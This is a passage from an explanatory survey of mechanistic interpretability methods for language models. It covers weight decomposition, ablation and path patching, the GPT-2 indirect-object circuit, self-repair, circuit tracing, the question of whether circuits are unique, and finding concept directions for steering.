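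Nobody can try every combination of masks, so VPD samples them in two ways. Stochastic masks use random values of r, while for adversarial masks an optimiser searches for values that make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on stochastic masks alone left flaws that let adversarial masks make the output worse than random.

The training loss has five terms. Two of them use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

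| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | Unimportant subcomponents can be removed in typical combinations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the worst masks the search finds | They can also be removed in unfavourable combinations |
| Importance minimality | The sum of the importances, each raised to a power | Few subcomponents are needed per token |
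| Frequency minimality | Importance on many tokens, slightly more than in proportion | Unrelated computations get separate subcomponents |
| Delta penalty | The size of Δ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The frequency term favors splitting a subcomponent that serves unrelated computations. Suppose one subcomponent serves two such computations, each on four tokens of a batch. The importance term is 8 whether this subcomponent stays whole or is split into two with four tokens each. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's total importance by the base-2 logarithm of one plus that total, so it is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, for the shared subcomponent and about 18.6 for the two separate ones.

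The adversarial search also needs limits. In a network with superposition, many unused circuits each add a little noise, which normally averages out. An unrestricted search could keep all the noise that pushes the output one way and remove the rest. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues restrict the search to the same r values for a whole batch of texts. This favours masks that exploit systematic flaws over masks tuned to one text.

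### How much of the model the parts recover

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, a token position needs 205 of those 9,972, or about 2.1%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not divide the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores.

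Many of the parts have recognisable roles. One subcomponent in an attention matrix responds to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be". A more systematic check used an intruder test, in which a language model sees several texts that activate a part and must pick out one that doesn't. Once very small importances had been filtered out, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders, which imitate MLP layers with a wider, sparser network. When VPD was given up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed roughly the same, at 6,500–7,000 by a somewhat different count. The transcoders used their extra latents to split broad concepts into narrower ones.

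The parts do not line up with architectural units such as attention heads. For example, the main previous-token head in the second attention layer shares its behaviour with other heads in that layer. One query subcomponent spans these heads, and ablating it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query subcomponents changed little. Editing only the main head would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

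Removing subcomponents can also have a specific effect on the output. After an opening angle bracket and two variables, the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then shifts probability to other delimiters, so these subcomponents seem to help select the right kind of bracket.

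The parts explain different amounts of the model depending on which ones stay on. The table gives the loss on unseen text and the "pretraining compute recovered", the share of the original training after which the model had the same loss. All rows except the first leave out Δ.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4 |
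| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| Each at the strength of its importance | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The 205 subcomponents that the method identifies as important at a typical position are therefore enough for a working language model, but only one as good as the original was after about an eighth of its training. Perplexity rises from about 15 to about 19. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an earlier SAE that recovered 10% of GPT-4's training compute when it replaced a single layer, but they caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. An edit based only on the important subcomponents still leaves out a good deal of what the model does.

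A more serious weakness appears when a search chooses the masks adversarially. The search can change only the parts that the method classifies as unimportant, yet the divergence from the original output grows rapidly with the number of search steps.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masks produce something much worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is too strict a requirement because of the noise from superposition, and that robustness to the ablations somebody might realistically make is what matters. This is reasonable for a single planned edit, which can be tested directly, but less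 reassuring for anyone who wants to combine explanations of many inputs into one account of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness this would require.

VPD's advantage over transcoders depends on how the transcoders were trained. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. At a given sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way to reproduce each layer's output, however the researchers counted the active parts. But VPD is trained on the network's final output, and when they trained the transcoders on that too, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. One set of these retrained transcoders, with 16 active latents per layer, raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

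The transcoders did well only under the conditions they had been trained for. Those trained on the original network's activations raised the loss by 2.9–3.5 when each received inputs containing the errors of the ones before it. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. This stability matters for editing because an edit changes what later layers receive. VPD is probably more stable because a masked VPD model is still the original network with some of its weights weakened, while a transcoder is a different network trained to imitate part of it.

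Runs of VPD with different random seeds do not find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.48 for the write vectors and 0.52 for the read vectors. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the parts can still be useful for editing, but they may not be the network's only natural units.

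### Editing one subcomponent by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also used a subcomponent to change how the model completes emoticons. They wanted it to turn faces such as :) and ;-) into the surprised face :o. The edit had to act only where the model predicted an emoticon, because colons, semicolons and the letter X have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of these and left its read vector V unchanged, so it would still detect the same situation. They then replaced its write vector U, using the direction u_o that the model associates with the token "o":

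W′ = W − (U + α u_o/‖u_o‖)Vᵀ

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Multiplied out, the formula replaces the old subcomponent UVᵀ with −α(u_o/‖u_o‖)Vᵀ. The minus sign is needed because V·x happens to be negative when this subcomponent is active. If V·x is −2 and α is 3, the new subcomponent adds a vector of length 6 in the direction of "o", which raises that token's score.

Like a ROME edit, this is a rank-one change to an MLP matrix, so it affects any activation that overlaps with V, in proportion to the overlap. The network that predicts causal importance is not part of the edited model, so it cannot switch the edit off where the subcomponent is unimportant. A previously harmless weak response to V can now push the model towards "o", or away from it if the sign is reversed.

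To measure such off-target effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edited model with the original both on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on all tokens in the dataset where the subcomponent was not important. As a conventional alternative, they then trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix to predict "o" at the right places, with a penalty for changing the predictions on the surrounding tokens.

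The hand edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon, but the adapters generally did this while disturbing other text less. Adapters trained on only 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but text in general more. Those trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that "the example is cherry picked". They chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted exclusively to emoticons. They used the first interpretable editing technique they tried, and the model's last layer still processes the edited output, which may add to the side effects. They think the method shows some promise where labelled examples are hard to get or where the edit itself needs to be interpretable. Examples of emoticons are easy to get, since a simple text search would find plenty. The adapters' training examples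 also came from the decomposition, which had marked where the subcomponent was important. The experiment shows that a person can identify what a piece of the weights does and edit it with the intended effect, but it gives no reason yet to prefer this method to ordinary training.

One proposal is to combine subcomponent editing with adapter training by restricting the adapter's read or write vectors to those of chosen subcomponents. This might keep the edit interpretable while letting optimisation reduce its side effects.

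### Scaling to larger models

VPD takes a lot of compute. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Training compute is commonly estimated as proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that estimate, training the helper network alone took roughly twice as much compute as training the original model. VPD also has to be retuned for each new model, especially the two learning rates and the strength of the importance term. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need a larger helper too.

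Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the problem easier by tying the weights to concepts in the activations. Their method also divides a matrix into rank-one pieces, but it pairs each piece with one feature of a sparse encoder, similar to an SAE, that reads the residual stream. A piece contributes only when its feature is active, so the matrix's output is approximately

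y = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

where each g is 1 or 0. Training compares this sum with the output of the matrix itself, whereas VPD compares the final output of the whole network. This gives a direct training signal at every matrix, with no need to pass it back through all the later layers.

They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. To see whether these matched known mechanisms, they looked at a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Part of this circuit steers attention away from the repeated name. They found two pieces involved in this step, and removing both from the weights substantially suppressed the corresponding attention pattern. They also traced a step in the eighth MLP layer from specific broadcasters such as NBC and Fox to news in general. Other pieces were too coarse, including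 one that represented "a token following a name" when the known mechanism depends on which name it is.

In the larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, they decomposed only one matrix each. The table compares their method with their own runs of VPD, also on single matrices. Guessing would score 0.20 on the intruder test. The editing score is a measure of how selectively an edit changes a target feature, divided by the same measure for randomly chosen pieces.

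| Model | Intruder test, read-write pieces | Intruder test, VPD | Editing, read-write pieces | Editing, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

These results suggest that VPD fails in the larger models, but they come from Cao and colleagues, who developed a competing method. They used the same strength for VPD's importance term in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe this setting as one of the most sensitive. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the sparsity automatically and using more favourable activation thresholds, and report that their conclusions held. An independent comparison with careful tuning would provide stronger evidence.

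The editing test also suits the method, because it scores edits by their effect on SAE features, and the method's pieces are trained alongside very similar features. Even so, on Qwen-3-8B the edits changed the target feature only 0.053 times as much as the other features, so most of the change fell outside the target.

The method gains scale by dropping the original requirement that the pieces add up to the real weights. Cao and colleagues found that this requirement had mixed or negative effects in their tests, so they only require the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output on typical data. Subtracting a piece from the weights therefore removes something that behaves like part of the matrix but may not be part of it. The subtraction also affects every input, including those where the piece was supposed to be inactive. VPD has a similar gap between importance and weights, but its subcomponents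 nearly add up to the matrix.

### Training a network with few weights

Dividing the weights might be unnecessary if the network had few nonzero weights to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then prune the network down to the part needed for a simple task. The resulting circuits are often small enough to follow connection by connection, which makes it much clearer what changing a single weight would do. But sparser weights make a model of a given size less capable, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

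A readable circuit may still be unfaithful. Pruning looks for a small set of parts that can perform the task alone, but the full network may perform it differently, using parts that pruning removed. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection against methods that find circuits by learning which parts to mask, because these methods test the circuit with everything else removed. They think it very unlikely that such a circuit would still work under adversarial masks that leave the other parts partly on. Sparse weights leave fewer connections through which the rest of the network can interfere, but some interference is still possible. One could check for it directly by switching the pruned parts back on at various strengths, as VPD does during training.

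## How does one intervene on a computation inside the network?

A function-level intervention lasts for only one run of the network, so a researcher can try thousands of replacements one after another and see which ones change the output.

Most of these experiments measure a component's indirect effect. If the component puts out the value a on an input x, and the researcher replaces a with another value ã, this effect is

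IE = s(M(x)) − s(M(x | do(a = ã)))

where M is the network and s is some score of its output. In language models, the score usually comes from the logits, the numbers the model assigns to the possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities.

### Choosing the replacement value

Ablation methods differ in what they use for ã.

- **Zero ablation** sets the component's output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses its average output over a reference set of inputs.
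- **Resample ablation** uses the output it had on some other input.

Resample ablation is the same operation as activation patching, although researchers also patch activations to restore a behaviour and not only to remove it.

In a hypothetical network, component A writes a number to the output, and component B reads that number and writes −0.7 times its value. The output is y = A + B = 0.3A. On the input of interest, A is 10, so B is −7 and y is 3. A averages 6 over the reference inputs and is 2 on another input.

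| Ablation of A | A | B | y | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −7 | 3 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | −4.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Resample | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

These effects can all be correct, since each compares A's output with a different alternative. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, although it seems the most natural choice. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever stays the same across the reference inputs. If every reference prompt calls for a name, mean ablation of a component removes information about which name to give but keeps the information that a name should come next.

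Patching can also run in two directions. Given a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" version with a different answer, a researcher can copy corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, or copy clean activations into the corrupted run to see whether it returns, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these are different tests of a circuit. When a researcher copies the clean outputs of a circuit's components into a corrupted run, the clean signal can also spread through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

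### Changing what one component sends to another

Replacing a component's output changes it for every later component that reads it. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. In the example, setting A to 0 only on its direct route to the output gives y = 0 − 7 = −7, an effect of 10. Setting A to 0 only on its route to B gives y = 10 + 0 = 10, an effect of −7. The two effects add up to 3, the effect of zero ablation, though the match is exact only because this network is linear. A's direct effect is therefore much larger than the effect of ablating it, because B cancels most of A's direct contribution.

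Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for transformers. It measures what a head h sends to a receiver r, such as another head, in four steps.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and record all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with h's output taken from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its recorded output on the original prompt, but let the MLPs recompute.
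3. Record what r would compute from its input in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, change only r to the recorded value, let everything after r recompute, and measure the output.

Because the other heads are frozen in step 2, the change can reach r only directly or through MLPs.

### A circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used this method to explain how GPT-2 small performs a task that Cao and colleagues later used to check their pieces. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which is tiny compared with current models, but its circuit for this task is still a standard test case.

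They scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

They then worked backwards from the output, first patching the path from each head to the logits. Replacing any of three late heads sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing either of two others raised it. Next they looked for the heads that influence where those three attend, then for the heads that feed into these, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

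| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before and signal where |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
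| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are missing |

Path patching identifies which connections matter, but finding out what they carry takes further experiments. To study the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"), Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from other sentences. When the two names swapped places in the first clause, the heads sent the wrong position for the first "John" but the right name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now tended to prefer "John". When the heads sent the right position and a random name, the difference fell only to 2.45. Over six such combinations, the result was roughly

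logit difference = 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is inverted, and t is 1 for the right name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The heads therefore mostly send information about a position in the text. Ablation alone would have shown that the heads matter, but not what information they send.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find inputs that make the model fail. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating both names should lead to errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

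### Testing a proposed circuit

To test the circuit C against the full model M, they defined F(C) as the average logit difference when everything outside C is mean-ablated. They ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs in place, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They proposed three criteria.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

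**Completeness** requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. If a model had two identical circuits, each sufficient for the task, either one alone would be faithful but incomplete, because the model would still work without it. A circuit is therefore complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of its parts, where ∖K means "without K". There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

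**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to be needed. A head v passes if, for some set K of other heads in the circuit, removing both v and K gives a very different score from removing K alone. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the normal logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, which was better than the full circuit by this criterion, but it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's score while leaving out parts that would matter once someone intervened on it. The full circuit has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the search found such failures in it too.

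### Why removing a component can mislead

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. This is how they discovered the backup name movers. Such compensation is known as self-repair, and it can make important heads seem unimportant when they are removed.

The two negative name movers also contributed to the self-repair in this experiment, accounting for 39% of it according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). They normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to lower once the name movers are gone. Component B in the small example behaves the same way.

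Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the effect by comparing two changes. A component's direct effect, DE, is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. Then

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where each Δ is the value after ablation minus the value before. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the example with A and B, zero ablation of A gives −3 − (−10) = 7.

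Ablating single heads in several families of models led to self-repair on ordinary text, not only on sentences about Mary and John. Self-repair was common in the later layers, but its size varied, even for the same head. Later components might compensate for almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on another, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect did not predict the effect of ablation at all.

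Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in models trained without it.

Some of it is a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream and lowers the factor to S′, which magnifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

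Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the factor slightly, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. This drop is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They call this a rough indication, and elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Much of the remaining self-repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is removed. A few neurons often account for most of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of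 the direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons vary from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't find the repairing neurons once and switch them off.

Self-repair may not serve a purpose, despite its name. Ablation puts the network in states that no input would produce, and some of the compensation may be a side effect of those states. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. They also recommend either holding the normalisation factor fixed or using path patching. They think self-repair does limited damage to circuit research, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even greatly underestimating their effects seldom changes which ones stand out. The argument is weaker for components near the threshold, and for heads whose loss the network fully compensates for.

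Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the problem to one in neuroscience. Zebra finches stop singing at once when a certain brain region is temporarily silenced, but they recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. In both brains and networks, the measured effect of disabling a part depends on what the part does and on how the rest of the system responds to its loss. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component is thought to perform and which downstream quantities should change if that hypothesis is right. The experiments on the S-inhibition heads come close to this standard, because they tested both what the heads send and whether the output gets worse without it.

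### Replacing a layer with a readable substitute

Attention heads and MLP layers are large units that do many unrelated things. One way to obtain smaller ones is to replace an MLP's function with a transcoder, the wider, sparser imitation that Bushnaq and colleagues compared with VPD. Its units are called features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at Anthropic called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features at that layer are

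a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimate of the MLP's output at layer ℓ is the sum of what the features in layers 1 to ℓ write to it:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the real output, plus a penalty on active features. Without the penalty, the substitute might be more accurate but no easier to interpret than the original.

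When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. This substitute is too inaccurate to explain the original, so they build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, which makes the output match the original's exactly.

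With these parts frozen, a source feature with activation a_s contributes a_s × w to the input of a later feature, where w is the total weight of all the direct routes between them. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the predicted token. The full graph may have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

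One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing the first letter of that word in the right place, and these promote a feature for "DAG". The graph's error terms guarantee that it matches the model's output exactly, even if the features are wrong, so Ameisen and colleagues test graphs by intervening on the original model. They strengthen or weaken a feature's direction in the activations and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Here, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken the features for a first letter D and make "DAG" less likely. Across prompts, they report that the results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

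These tests check the steps in the graph but don't reveal the ones it omits. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moves but not why the head attends to one token instead of another. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention. For the indirect object task, such a graph would miss how the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, which is the core of the circuit. According to Knowledge Atlas, a third-party set of notes on the method, only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight, though this figure is second-hand and depends on what counts as satisfying.

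In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic describes circuit-tracing graphs as partly revealing a model's steps. The library it released, *circuit-tracer*, lets anyone build these graphs for models with published weights and set features to chosen values. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

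### Does a behaviour have only one circuit?

A researcher who wants to change a behaviour through its circuit needs to know whether another reasonable method would have found a different circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in the replacement value, in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, and in whether they ablated at every token or only at chosen ones.

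These choices affected the indirect object circuit's score. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave the score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and also lower when they ablated at every token position.

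The order of averaging also affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The averages are the same, so the circuit scores 100%. But if one first computes the percentage for each prompt, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and the other order gave much higher scores. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Their circuit therefore matches the model on average but often not on individual prompts.

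In some cases, the choice of ablation determines which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that a program had compiled from known instructions, so its workings were known. It reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys the information and shows that the connection is essential. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because they used resample ablation, or an approximation of it, while the reference answer assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference answer to match resample ablation, and had all three algorithms work on connections, the algorithms recovered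 it perfectly.

This kind of disagreement is harmless once researchers state what they want to explain. Zero ablation is suitable if that includes why the model outputs a name at all, but mean ablation is better if they only want to explain which name it outputs.

A harder problem is that several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 different ways. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Both give the right answers,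 but their intermediate steps differ, so they predict different results when someone changes one of those steps.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could stand for their intermediate variables. They found 159 different assignments of neurons to variables, some for each algorithm, for which swapping the variables' values between inputs had exactly the predicted effects. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

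The figures probably overstate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an extra neuron that does nothing useful. Méloux and colleagues also tested each circuit in isolation, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject a circuit that leaves out a working duplicate. A task with two binary inputs also offers few ways to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears with scale should show why. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

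If any of several circuits lets a researcher predict and control a behaviour, finding one of them may be enough for that purpose. It is not enough to disable the behaviour, because the model may still produce it through parts outside that circuit.

Different circuits may also carry out the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models do so without first identifying the algorithm. They alter components outside a model's circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged, and compare the altered model's activations with those of the original and of the other model. If the altered model is no closer to the original than the other model is, the two models count as equivalent. The score runs from 0, when the altered model is always closer to the original, to 1, when there is no consistent difference.

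They first tried this on transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect object task, the average score between GPT-2 models and models from the Pythia family was 0.13. It was 0.73 within GPT-2 and 0.92 within Pythia, even though the Pythia models ranged from about a hundred million to almost three billion weights. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that each family solves the task in its own way at every size examined.

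A description of the algorithm may therefore apply to a larger model of the same family even when a list of heads does not. However, Sun and Toneva's method requires a known circuit to determine which components can safely be altered. If the ablations used to identify the circuit missed a backup head, the method could alter that head and treat the result as the same algorithm.

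## How does one intervene on a latent concept?

Two models that perform a task with different components may still represent the same concepts, and a researcher can change a concept without identifying the heads and neurons involved. For example, to make a language model continue film reviews more negatively, they have to find out how its activations represent sentiment and then change those activations. The concept is latent because researchers usually have to calculate its value from many activations.

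### Do concepts correspond to directions?

Most concept-level methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the activations. Early support came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The pattern doesn't always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

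Studies of language models in the survey found directions for a broader range of concepts, including the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. When researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge.

There are two reasons to expect such directions. A network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily read from a direction or write to it, and its normalisation steps mainly change a vector's length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives both reasons but concludes that the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction, is almost certainly false for transformers.

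The days of the week are a counterexample, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent them on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can move every day forward by one.

The weak form, in which some concepts have directions, is hard to refute because a failure with one concept or model is little evidence about others. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, dataset and exact definition of the concept for each claim. The definition can determine the result, as in the Othello model, where linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at identifying pieces as black or white but 99% accurate at identifying them as "mine" or "yours". How often two things occur together in text may also matter. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear relation between countries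 and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. One is that a linear classifier can read a concept from the activations, and another is that adding a vector to the activations can change the concept. Intervening requires the second, which does not follow from the first. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier may separate two groups of activations even if no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

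### Finding a direction from examples

The simplest method compares texts that have a property with texts that lack it. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, give the formula for this difference of means, which is

d = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer. For sentiment, the examples could be good and bad film reviews.

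As Tallini and colleagues point out, the direction d includes every difference between the two sets, intended or not, so the result depends on how well the sets match. Suppose a model stores sentiment s and text length l in two numbers, h = (s + l, l). If the positive reviews have an average sentiment of 1, the negative ones have −1, and both sets have the same average length, then d is (2, 0), and adding it changes only sentiment. If the positive reviews are also longer by 1 on average, d is (3, 1), and adding it increases length too.

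Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a text is positive as

p = σ(w·h + b)

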